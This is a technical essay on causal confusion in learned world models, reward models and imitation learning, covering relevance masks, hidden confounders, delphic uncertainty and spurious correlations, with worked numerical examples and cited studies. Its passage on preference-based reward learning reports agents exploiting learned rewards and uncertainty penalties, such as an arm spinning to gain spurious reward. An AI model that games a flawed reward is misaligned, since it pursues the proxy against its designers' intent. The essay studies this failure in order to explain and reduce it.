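| The same without the agent's horizontal position | −0.98 |
| Only whether the agent is carrying the key | −0.98 |
| The six relevant ones and the fixed colour | −0.45 |
| The six relevant ones, the fixed colour and the flipping bit | −0.39 |
| The six relevant ones and the position of the jumping object | −0.62 |
| Only the six irrelevant ones | 0.00 |

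One wrongly included feature can do this much damage because its error may exceed all the others combined. One model, with noise only in the irrelevant features, has an error of 2.06 on the fixed colour and none on the relevant features. A second model, with noise only in the relevant features, has errors that add up to 1.41. With the correct mask, the first model's average error is 0 and the second's is 0.23. With the colour included and all seven features weighted equally, the averages are 0.29 and 0.20, so the first model ranks below the second even though it succeeds in 97% of episodes and the second in 37%. An uncertainty penalty could go wrong in the same way if the mask wrongly included an unfamiliar wall colour.

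The table does not show that leaving out a cause is safe, because noise in all six relevant features rises and falls together in the controlled models, so any one of them can stand in for the rest. Wang and colleagues warn that leaving out a cause would do more harm with a trained model. A missing cause can still be the more dangerous mistake for an agent that uses the mask to decide when to be careful.

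Even a correct mask can do harm if designers use it in the wrong place. The next table shows results for networks trained on 20,000 recorded steps, which differ in which parts of the prediction error counted in training.

| What training emphasised | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Picking up the key and opening the door | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
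| The relevant features | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| The relevant features only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

The network trained without the irrelevant features had the lowest decision-relevant error but almost always failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to its simulated futures drifting away from the training data. If the network still took all twelve features as input, its untrained guesses about six of them would have fed into each later prediction. Removing those inputs as well might have prevented the failure. The failure is therefore a reason to keep irrelevant features in a model's training, but not necessarily to count them when computing uncertainty.

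Another network learned from 12,000 steps of random movement, which rarely included picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, its prediction for "carrying the key" was 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The goal therefore appeared unreachable and the agent never succeeded, although the network's average errors were small. No analysis of those predictions could have shown that the key matters, because an agent's own data can reveal a cause only if the agent's behaviour produces that cause's effects.

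In a second task in the same world, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model that was noisy about the colour with one that was noisy about the flipping bit. Both succeeded in 97% of episodes on the original task. On the new task, the model that was noisy about the colour succeeded in 82%, and 35 of its 240 episodes ended in the hazard, while the other still succeeded in 97%. No amount of reward data from the first task could reveal this difference.

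### When the reward itself is learned

The grid agent at least received a correct reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, so designers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. If the model gives behaviours A and B total rewards r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer B with probability

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

so a difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the recorded choices. The agent then learns to maximise the model's reward.

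Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that large amounts of preference data did not prevent causal confusion. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program judged the comparisons using the true reward, so inconsistent human judgments did not cause the errors.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
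|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the agent exploited this by moving at speeds that rarely appeared in the data. The reward model scored the spinning policy at 45.0 and the good policy at 3.4. Removing features that do not affect the true reward greatly improved reaching, which supports using a mask.

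Removing them did not fix the feeding task, where the misleading feature was a real cause. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the model learned that moving it further in that direction is good, even past the mouth and behind the head. A mask that correctly kept the spoon's position would not have prevented this. Leaving out real causes also did harm. When Tien and colleagues removed the food from the reward model's inputs, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food.

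They also tried to make the agent cautious by penalising behaviour unlike the reward model's training data. Performance became even worse, because the agent exploited the penalty too.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried to choose more informative comparisons. In some of their gridworld tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. Their method selects the recording expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward model, then places it in a full ranking of the recordings chosen so far.

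This gave a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks, for example 17.65 against 8.70 in a task with lava. The evidence is weak, because each task had only five runs and the improvement was small in two of them. Selecting single pairs by expected information, without the ranking, was often no better than the ordinary method. The method also chooses only among existing recordings, so if none shows the agent stopping away from the goal, no comparison can reveal that still water is worthless.

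### Features that an agent can test separately

All of these searches depend on having the right variables to test. In the itch-scratching task, the reward model's data contained the causes, but in a form the network could not combine correctly. Using more data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant features did not produce a successful policy. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues supplied a ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

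This problem is harder with camera images. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) notes that the internal features of world models often mix several causes, and adds a module intended to separate them. Without an explicit causal model, changing one internal feature may not correspond to any single change in the world. The language models in the discovery benchmarks didn't face this difficulty because they were given variables that were already measured and named. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score therefore doesn't show that a robot could find the causes of its reward from pixels.

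### Why caution keeps an agent ignorant

Even with separate features and a decisive experiment available, a cautious agent may never run it. After the 100 cases in which cup and wall always matched, the cup robot's score for a near cup in a blue room was −1.41, compared with 0 for standing still. The whole of that score was the penalty for uncertainty. If the robot grasped in this situation k times and earned an average reward of 1, the linear model would give

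predicted reward = 2k / (1 + 2k)

variance = 2 / (1 + 2k)

After one grasp, the score would be 0.67 − 0.82 = −0.15. After two, it would be 0.80 − 0.63 = 0.17, and the robot would pick up cups in blue rooms from then on. But it never makes the first grasp. More work in the old rooms doesn't help, and the robot's records become more one-sided the longer it avoids those cups.

The robot estimates that a trial grasp has an expected reward of 0, the same as standing still, so a curious agent would try it at once. But the robot's records also fit a blue room where it is penalised for touching anything. Removing the penalty for uncertainty would therefore remove both the needless caution and the protection against that possibility.

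The practical solution is to experiment where mistakes do little harm. A designer can place nearby cups in rooms of several colours in a simulator, or override the robot's alarm for a few supervised grasps. The discovery benchmarks assume such conditions, since their experiments use up a budget but never break anything. They test whether an agent can design a good experiment, but not whether it can judge which experiments are safe to run.

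Another way is to let a person act, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does when it defers to its mentor. If the mentor picks up a near cup in a blue room, the robot observes the missing case without taking the risk itself. But the person may be responding to something the robot can't see, such as a warning from a colleague. Schulte and Poupart's guarantee would not apply then, because it covers only actions whose causes the learner can see.

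## What hidden confounders do to each method

Suppose that a self-driving system learns from records of human drivers. The roads were icy half of the time, but nobody recorded when. Drivers slowed down on 90% of icy roads and 10% of clear ones, and they crashed at these rates:

| Road | Driving fast | Driving slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Icy | 40% | 20% |
| Clear | 2% | 1% |

Slowing down halves the risk on both surfaces. But nine out of ten slow drives took place on ice, so the crash rate for slow drives in the logs is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%. Only one in ten fast drives took place on ice, so their crash rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%. If everyone had to slow down, half of the drives would be on ice and the crash rate would be 10.5%. If everyone had to drive fast, it would be 21%. Driving fast therefore looks about three times safer in the logs, even though it is more dangerous.

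More logs make the estimates more precise without correcting their bias. With 10,000 logged drives, half of them slow, the standard error of the 18.1% figure is about 0.5 percentage points. With a million, it is about 0.05. The members of an ensemble would then agree almost perfectly, so a pessimistic planner would subtract almost nothing for disagreement, even though the predicted crash rate for fast driving would still be 15 percentage points too low.

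### Why the usual safeguards miss the error

The system could correct the mistake by acting. If it chose its own speed without seeing the ice, its choices would be unrelated to the ice, and its own records would show crash rates of 10.5% and 21%. Schulte and Poupart's argument about online learning applies here, but the system would have to crash to collect the evidence. The cost test of Farid and colleagues has the same drawback. If the system always drove fast and expected crashes in 5.8% of drives, the test would need about 100 drives, and 21 crashes, to detect the error at the 1% level.

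A relevance mask doesn't help either. Speed does cause crashes, so a mask should keep it, but the estimate of its effect is still wrong. The mask can't include ice because ice isn't in the data. A mask could even increase the error by dropping a feature that carries information about the ice. Suppose the car has a thermometer that reads "freezing" on 90% of icy roads and 10% of clear ones. A strict causal mask would drop the reading because it doesn't cause crashes. Yet comparing fast and slow drives separately for each reading, then averaging the results, reduces the false advantage of driving fast from 12.3 points to 3.4. Driving fast still looks safer because the thermometer is sometimes wrong.

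Recalibrating the uncertainty can fail for the same reason. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) study world models whose error ranges become unreliable when a new policy visits different situations. They weight each past case by how much more often the new policy would produce that state and action. They tested this on 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm, resampled so that large movements, which the model predicted poorly, became more common. Without weighting, ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time did so only 55.0% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.9%.

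The method assumes that the outcome depends on the recorded state and action in the same way under both policies. Resampling guaranteed this in the experiment, but it is false on the icy road. The crash rate in slow drives is 18.1% in the logs, but would be 10.5% if the system always slowed down. If the records contain only speed, every slow drive gets the same weight, so the weighted rate is still 18.1%.

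### When a false relation passes the invariance test

Comparing environments can expose a false relation only if the relation differs between them. Suppose the logs come from two cities with the same share of ice and the same driving habits. Slow drivers crash in 18.1% of drives in both cities and fast drivers in 5.8%, so the false relation is invariant. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) would accept it. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) would avoid the error only because the overall crash rate is also the same in both cities, so the empty set of features passes the test too and ICP returns no features.

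Now suppose that the second city has ice only 20% of the time. Its slow drivers crash in 14.2% of drives and its fast drivers in 3.0%. The relation between speed and crashes differs between the cities, and so does the overall crash rate, so no set of features passes the invariance test. ICP again returns an empty set, although speed is a cause. *Causal Dantzig* (2017), which develops a method for linear models with hidden variables, notes that under hidden confounding even the true causal parents can fail this test. An agent that used the empty set as a relevance mask would ignore speed.

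Some hidden variables don't cause this problem. Peters and colleagues allow for some hidden variables as long as none confounds the observed causes with the outcome. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, a 2024 paper, considers a hidden direct cause of the outcome that doesn't directly affect the other direct causes. With enough interventions, its method finds the observed direct causes and the observed causes of the hidden one. If drivers ignored ice, the method could keep air temperature as a substitute for ice. Real drivers respond to ice, so the result doesn't cover the example.

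*Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (2018) also extends ICP, to handle hidden variables with a few distinct values, such as icy and clear. The method fits a separate regression for each hidden value and tests whether these regressions stay the same across environments. It could work for stopping distances, which might form two visible groups, but not from crash records alone, because a mixture of two crash rates looks exactly like a single rate in between.

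Environments can also serve as *instruments*. An instrument changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs change prices without changing demand, so comparing periods of cheap and expensive fuel shows how price affects sales. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) calls hidden confounding perhaps the most prominent violation of ICP's assumptions and shows that environments can serve as instruments in a regression model.

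In the icy-road example, the instrument could be a warning sign that lights up on random days. Suppose that when it is lit, all drivers slow down on ice and 60% do so on clear roads. The share of slow drives rises from 50% to 80%, and the crash rate falls from 11.95% to 10.7%. Dividing 1.25 points by 0.3 suggests that slowing down prevents 4.2 crashes per 100 drives. This correctly favours slowing down, whereas ICP would return nothing for the same days. But the estimate is below the true average of 10.5 because most of the drivers who responded to the sign were on clear roads, where slowing down matters little. It would be exact if slowing down prevented equally many crashes on both surfaces. We can't tell from the records whether it does, or whether the sign also made drivers more attentive.

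### Uncertainty about what the logs leave out

If the logs can't rule out a hidden confounder, an agent could count that possibility as uncertainty. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) calls this *delphic uncertainty*, the spread among world models that fit the data equally well but differ in their assumptions about hidden confounders. *BECAUSE* instead tries to correct for confounders and doesn't report a separate uncertainty about them.

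Here are two such models, or "compatible worlds", for the driving logs:

| World | Crash rate if everyone slows down | Crash rate if everyone drives fast |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounder | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| Hidden ice, as described above | 10.5% | 21% |
| Standard deviation across the two | 3.8 points | 7.6 points |

Both worlds produce exactly the same logs, so more logs can't reduce the spread. Pace and colleagues therefore split the variance of a predicted value Q into three parts:

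Var(Q) = aleatoric part + epistemic part + Var_w(average Q in world w)

The first two parts are averages over the worlds, and the last is the delphic uncertainty. Delphic uncertainty is also epistemic in a broad sense, because recording the ice or assigning speeds at random would remove it. But Pace and colleagues use "epistemic" only for uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce.

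To estimate the delphic part, they train several models with different architectures and different starting assumptions about the hidden variable z. Each model infers z from a whole recorded episode, then learns how the recorded policy π_b and the value of its actions, Q_b, depend on z. The value of a new policy π in world w is

Q_w(s, a) = average of [ π(a | s) / π_b(a | s, z) ] × Q_b(s, a, z)

The fraction corrects for how often the recorded policy chose the action under each value of z. In the icy world, a slow drive on ice gets the weight 1/0.9 and a slow drive on a clear road gets 1/0.1. This restores the equal shares of ice and clear road, and with them the correct rate of 10.5%. The variance of Q_w across worlds is the delphic uncertainty u_d, which the agent subtracts during learning:

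penalised value = usual value − λ u_d(s, a)

The usual value is still estimated from the confounded logs, so the penalty has to outweigh the error rather than correct it. When value is measured as the chance of arriving safely, the estimates from the logs are 0.819 for slow driving and 0.942 for fast driving. Their variances are 0.0014 and 0.0058, so the penalty weight λ must exceed about 28 before the agent slows down.

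The choice of worlds matters even more. The logs show how often slow drivers crashed, but not how often the fast drivers would have crashed if they had slowed down. Without any assumption about the hidden variable, that share could be anything from 0% to 100%. The crash rate could then be anywhere from 9.1% to 59.1% if everyone slowed down, and from 2.9% to 52.9% if everyone drove fast. Both ranges are 50 points wide, so if the worlds were spread evenly over them, both actions would get the same penalty and the agent would still drive fast. The method helps in the two-world example because one of the worlds happens to be true. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that how best to choose the set of worlds is an open question, and it can't be answered from the logs.

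Their experiments suggest that the estimate responds to confounding. They measure its strength by Γ, the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same action under two values of the hidden variable. For the icy road, Γ is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, the doctor's policy could see whether a patient had diabetes, but the learner could not. Delphic uncertainty grew with Γ and did not shrink with more data. It was highest for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment whose effects diabetes confounded.

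They also used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays and hid some variables from the learner. The table shows estimated treatment scores, where higher is better. CQL is the standard pessimistic method they added the delphic penalty to.

| Hidden from the learner | Γ | Behaviour cloning | CQL | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 chosen variables | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
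| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Nothing | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped where the hidden variables strongly influenced treatment and made little difference elsewhere. Most of the 95% intervals are about one point either way, so the small losses in the last two rows may be due to chance. Pace and colleagues used the variables they had hidden to compute the scores, but doctors may also have acted on things nobody recorded, such as a patient's appearance, which could bias the scores.

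Like other measures based on value, delphic uncertainty ignores variables that don't affect the decision. It can also reveal a mistake that every member of an ensemble has learned, if at least one of the worlds it compares does not share that mistake.

### Copying an expert who sees more

Hidden confounders can also mislead an imitator, even though it doesn't predict reward. Researchers dispute whether the original benchmarks for causal confusion contained any. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations generally contain hidden confounders when the expert could see part of the state that the imitator can't.

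*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which drones film highway traffic from above. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the correct action depends on both the front car's movement and its tail light. The driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. In the drone's records, for each movement of the front car, the driver takes each action half of the time. An imitator that copies these proportions perfectly chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

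Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *imitable* if the records and the causal diagram determine a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards in every model consistent with the diagram. They prove that this is possible exactly when the imitator can observe a set of features Z such that

action ⊥ reward given Z, in the diagram without the arrows that leave the action

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Removing those arrows removes the action's own effects, so the condition requires that, once Z is known, the expert's choice gives no further information about the reward. If such a set exists, the imitator only has to copy how often the expert takes each action for each value of Z. The tail light and the ice each violate the condition because they affect both the driver's action and the reward. An imitator of the human drivers would slow down at random in half of its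 drives. It would crash in 15.75% of all its drives, compared with 11.95% for the drivers.

The criterion can also determine which features the policy uses as inputs. In another version of the highway example, the records include whether a car on the left brakes, which depends on the tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the reward. An imitator that reacts to the left car makes its own speed depend on the weather, which the expert never did. The criterion therefore drops the left car's braking and keeps the front car's speed. In a simulation, the resulting policy almost matched the expert's distribution of rewards, with a distance of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for a policy that used both features.

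If no suitable set exists, imitation is sometimes still possible, depending on the records. Zhang and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks for an observed variable that carries all of the action's effect on the reward. The imitator can then try to reproduce that variable's distribution.

Longer tasks need a further condition, which Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) give in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. They check each action in a diagram where the imitator has already taken over all later actions. An early action may fail the original condition and still be harmless if the later actions remove its influence on the reward. Their single-action example shows that a missing sensor matters only if the remaining ones can't make up for it. A human driver hears car horns, but the imitating car has no microphones. If its cameras cover the front, back and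 sides, it can work out when a horn would sound. Without side cameras, its reward falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever policy it uses.

Checking whole histories becomes impractical over a thousand steps. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) instead checks a fixed window of recent steps. In one of its tasks, a four-legged robot crosses a maze while wind pushes it and disturbs its compass. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the imitator has only the compass. The compass predicts the expert's turns in training, and a policy that relies on it steers into walls when the wind changes. The criterion drops the compass and keeps position, joint angles and velocities.

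The two new algorithms reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored causes almost always failed. Earlier causal methods reached 71% and 13% on the large maze. The mask didn't restore the missing orientation, so exact imitation was still impossible, but the other features were informative enough.

All of these results depend on a correct causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues designed the hidden variables in their simulations, so they knew the diagram. Outside simulations, researchers can sometimes use records to rule out a proposed diagram, but not to establish that it includes every hidden confounder.

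### Using the past as an instrument

Some disturbances are hidden from the expert as well. A drone's recorded movement may reflect the pilot's knowledge of a no-fly zone, which the imitator should try to infer, or a gust of wind, which it should not copy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, handle both together. They model the recorded action as

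a = π_E(s, u) + e

where π_E is the expert's policy, s the recorded state, u the information that only the expert has, and e noise that neither of them sees. The noise also affects the state, so it confounds the two. Behaviour cloning from the full history would learn the expert's average action plus whatever the history reveals about e.

Their solution uses the history up to k steps earlier as an instrument. It helps to predict the present state, but if the effects of the noise last for fewer than k steps, it gives no information about the present noise. The right policy π_h then satisfies

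E[ a − π_h(present history) | history k steps ago ] = 0

Suppose a drone was z metres off course some time ago and a recent gust has pushed it another u metres, so it is now s = z + u metres off. The pilot steers back by s while the gust adds u to the recorded movement, so a = −s + u = −z. If z and u are independent and equally variable, behaviour cloning learns a = −0.5s and corrects only half of each error. When z increases by one metre, s rises by one metre on average and a falls by one. Dividing the change in a by the change in s gives the pilot's rule, a = −s.

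The algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the present history and action from the old history, then trains the policy on the generated data. The condition above concerns averages, so the policy's average output over many generated histories should match the average action. The published pseudocode compares individual pairs instead. If the model generated realistic pairs, that comparison would reintroduce the noise's influence, so the implementation presumably has to separate or average the pairs.

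Shao and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the imitator loses over T steps:

imitation gap ≤ T² (c ε ν + 2δ)

Here ε is the remaining error in the condition, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c measures how strongly the noise disturbs the outcome. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's private information the history does not reveal. With T = 100, c = 0.5, ν = 2 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 1 if δ is zero and 3 if δ is also 0.0001. More data can reduce ε but not δ. Both ν and the difficulty of the task grow with k, because an older history predicts the present less well.

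The tests of DML-IL used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, in a simulated ticket market and three simulated walking tasks. In the walking tasks, only the expert knew the target speed, and wind-like noise affected both states and actions. DML-IL came closest to the expert in all four tasks. Behaviour cloning did little better than chance in the ticket market, and giving it the history without the instrument hardly helped. A method with the instrument but no history did better, though it could only use an average value for what the expert knew. In the ticket market, DML-IL lost almost all of its advantage over that method at k = 20.

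The designers have to supply k or an upper limit on it, and Shao and colleagues concede that its value generally can't be verified. A few seconds may be enough for a gust, but a steady wind can last for a whole flight. The noise must also be additive. If wind changed how strongly the drone responded to the controls, the condition would no longer identify the pilot's policy.

### Noisy measurements of a hidden state

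Ice differs from a gust because the driver reacts to it and the car can partly detect it, for instance through wheel slip. Bo and Ghassami (2026) study such cases in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, with road friction as one example. The expert responds to the present state and to friction a moment earlier, while the learner has only a noisy measurement of that friction. Behaviour cloning may fail in a new place whether or not it uses the measurement, because a differently calibrated sensor misleads it if it does, and otherwise it still relies on how often each state coincided with low friction in training.

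Bo and Ghassami therefore aim for a different policy. For each state, it takes the action that the expert would choose most often if someone set that state from outside while friction varied as usual. Their method, CausIL, estimates this from two imperfect signs of friction, the noisy measurement W and the previous state Z:

P(action if state is set to s) = P(action | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W)

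Each P is a table of probabilities, and the exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix. Suppose ice covers 30% of roads overall but 70% of those where a car is behind slow traffic. As before, drivers slow down on 90% of icy roads and 10% of clear ones. A traction light comes on in 80% of icy cases and 10% of clear ones, and the previous state shows whether the car has just skidded.

| Situation | Traction light on | Driver slows down |
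|---|---|---|
| Behind slow traffic, after a skid | 73% | 82% |
| Behind slow traffic, no skid | 45% | 50% |
| Slow traffic placed on a random road | 31% | To be estimated |

The light's overall rate of 31% equals −0.5 × 73% + 1.5 × 45%. Applying the same weights to the last column gives −0.5 × 82% + 1.5 × 50% = 34%, which is the rate we would see among drivers on a random road, since 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. The calculation works without a record of the ice because ice alone accounts for the differences between the first two rows.

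That is also the method's untestable assumption. A driver who slows down out of fright after a skid, whether or not the road is icy, would violate it. The two signs must also distinguish at least as many conditions as the hidden state has. We can check whether the matrix has an inverse, but we can't check whether the hidden state includes a third condition that nobody thought of, such as wet leaves.

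In simulations, CausIL stayed accurate when the sensor or the dynamics changed, while at least one form of behaviour cloning got worse in each case. Bo and Ghassami also tested it on real vital signs from intensive care, with blood lactate as the hidden state. CausIL made fewer errors than behaviour cloning when the patients or the measurements changed. The data contained no treatment decisions, so they simulated the expert according to their own model. The test therefore shows that CausIL can handle realistic patient data when its assumptions about the expert hold, but not that real doctors satisfy those assumptions.

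The target policy can also be worse than ordinary imitation when nothing has changed. Behind slow traffic, drivers in the records slow down in 66% of cases, because ice is likely there. CausIL's policy uses the 34% figure instead and keeps its speed. At the earlier crash rates, this raises the crash risk there from 14.3% to 28.6%. The finished policy takes only the present state as input, so it would keep its speed even with the traction light on.

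## What happens when an ignored feature begins to matter

A mask that excludes wall colour from the agent's uncertainty estimate prevents false alarms when the walls are repainted. But if colour starts to affect reward, the agent gets no warning and stays as confident as before.

A feature can start to matter because the task changes, as in the gridworld where colour came to mark the hazard. The surroundings can also change, so that a box from the background ends up in the robot's path. Sometimes the feature was a cause all along but never varied. If a conveyor belt stood still throughout training, a model that omits belt speed predicts the training rewards as well as one that includes it, but fails when the belt moves.

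Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, give a formal definition that covers the belt. Let Z be the features that predict the outcome Y everywhere, and let O be only some of them. They call O *over-invariant* if

E_train[Y | O] = E_train[Y | Z] but E_test[Y | O] ≠ E_test[Y | Z]

The two predictions are equal in training, so no check on the training data can show that O leaves something out. Wang and colleagues argue that methods such as invariant risk minimization make this mistake more likely, because using fewer features lowers the risk of violating the invariance condition. In a synthetic test with eight invariant features, two such methods relied on some far more than on others. The test doesn't show that this did any harm, since any one of the eight would be enough to identify the label at least about 98% of the time.

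### Two masks at even odds

Suppose again that the cup robot has seen 100 cases in which cup and wall always matched. Its designers believe that only one of the two features matters but don't know which, so they give the cup-only and wall-only masks a probability of one half each. The last column of the table subtracts one standard deviation, as before.

| Scene | Cup-only prediction | Wall-only prediction | Average | Variance | Score after penalty |
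|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cup, white room | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Near cup, blue room | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Far cup, white room | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Far cup, blue room | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.01 | −1.09 |

For a near cup in a blue room, the variance is 1/101 + 0.99², or about 0.01 + 0.98. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew which mask was right, and the second comes from not knowing. A robot with only one of the masks would have a variance of 0.01 in all four scenes. A robot with both has a higher variance only where they disagree, and it still works normally in the white room.

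Now suppose that someone supervises one grasp of a near cup in a blue room, and it earns a reward of 1. The noise has variance 1, so the odds in favour of the cup-only mask become

exp( [(1 + 0.99)² − (1 − 0.99)²] / (2 × 1.01) ) ≈ 7

to 1. The average prediction for the next such grasp rises to 0.75 and the variance falls to 0.43. The score is then 0.10, so the robot picks up the cup. The full two-feature model needed two successful grasps to get this far, because it also allowed for rewards that depend on both features. A single reward can mislead, however. If the cup is what matters, noise still makes the reward negative in about one grasp in six, which favours the wrong mask.

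Designers who are almost sure that paint is harmless could start with odds of 99 to 1 for the cup-only mask. The robot would then grasp near cups in blue rooms straight away, with a score of 0.75. Suppose the designers are wrong and each of these grasps earns −1. After two penalties, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the robot stops. A robot with only the cup-only mask stops only after 87 penalties, because its model can only average them with the 100 old cases.

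Keeping a little doubt about the mask therefore does almost no harm while the mask is right and limits the damage when it is wrong. De Haan and colleagues' disagreement score applies the same idea to a much larger set of masks. But the protection depends on the right mask being in the set. If every mask in the set leaves out a warning light, the disagreement score won't rise when the light comes on.

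### Unfamiliar scenes with a familiar clue

A network that learns a spurious correlate behaves much like one given the wrong mask. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often the background matched the bird. They then showed the networks scenes of water and land without birds. A detector should flag these scenes as unfamiliar, because neither label is right. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary bird images and counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted.

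| Unfamiliar images | Background matches bird in 50% of training images | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land without a bird | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes (the iSUN collection) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Numbers (the SVHN collection) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The networks labelled 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds. The cup robot would be making the same mistake if it reached confidently for a cup in a white room that contains no cup. The rise in the first row could partly be chance, since results varied by about 12 percentage points between runs. The rises in the other two rows are larger, so the correlation seems to have weakened the alarm even for images without the misleading background.

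Better detectors helped mainly with the unrelated images. When the background matched in 70% of cases, a detector based on distance from the training features reduced the share of unrelated images missed from 47.5% to 0.8%. For images of water and land without birds, the share missed fell only from 74.7% to 69.4%.

Later work has made uneven progress. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) compared 11 existing detectors with a new one, SPROD, on five datasets with strong spurious correlations. SPROD averages the features of each class into a prototype, then makes separate prototypes for the training images that the first ones misclassify. Waterbirds on land, for example, get their own prototype. SPROD flags a new image as unfamiliar if it is far from every prototype. It missed 49.1% of unfamiliar images on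 average, compared with 58.4% for the next best detector. It missed 4.7% on the bird images but 93.7% on a dataset of faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the unfamiliar images showed bald men.

The method needs some exceptions in the training data, such as waterbirds on land, and the cup robot's two rooms contained none. Part of the success on birds also seems to come from the pretrained network, since a simple nearest-neighbour detector using the same network missed only 4.8% of the birdless scenes. Further training on the bird images generally made detection worse, perhaps because it discarded details that didn't help tell the two kinds of bird apart.

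Li and colleagues give an example of such a loss. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537, where guessing would score 0.5. The training task did not require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them.

They also tried giving the detector the equivalent of a relevance mask, keeping only the combinations of features that best separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Its score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one kind of novelty made the detector worse at recognising others. So even designers who know which features the task needs don't know which ones will reveal the next hazard.

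Average scores can make the problem look rarer than it is. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, so researchers often infer that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from averaging over very different kinds of new data. For example, a robot that does well on average across new rooms may still fail in all the blue ones.

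### When a distractor becomes an obstacle

A robot can ignore an object in one calculation and take it into account in another. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* with a real arm that moved a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. One network proposed several movements, a world model predicted what the camera would see after each, and a vision-language model rejected the dangerous movements and chose the best of the rest.

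Unfamiliar objects disrupted the world model's predictions. When someone put a pressure cooker between the board and the pan, the model's images showed it warped or left it out, and the checker approved a movement that would have hit the cooker. The disruption also affected familiar things, so the pepper sometimes disappeared or a failed grasp appeared to succeed. Methods that learn to filter out distractors don't solve this, because an object that was irrelevant during training may later be in the way.

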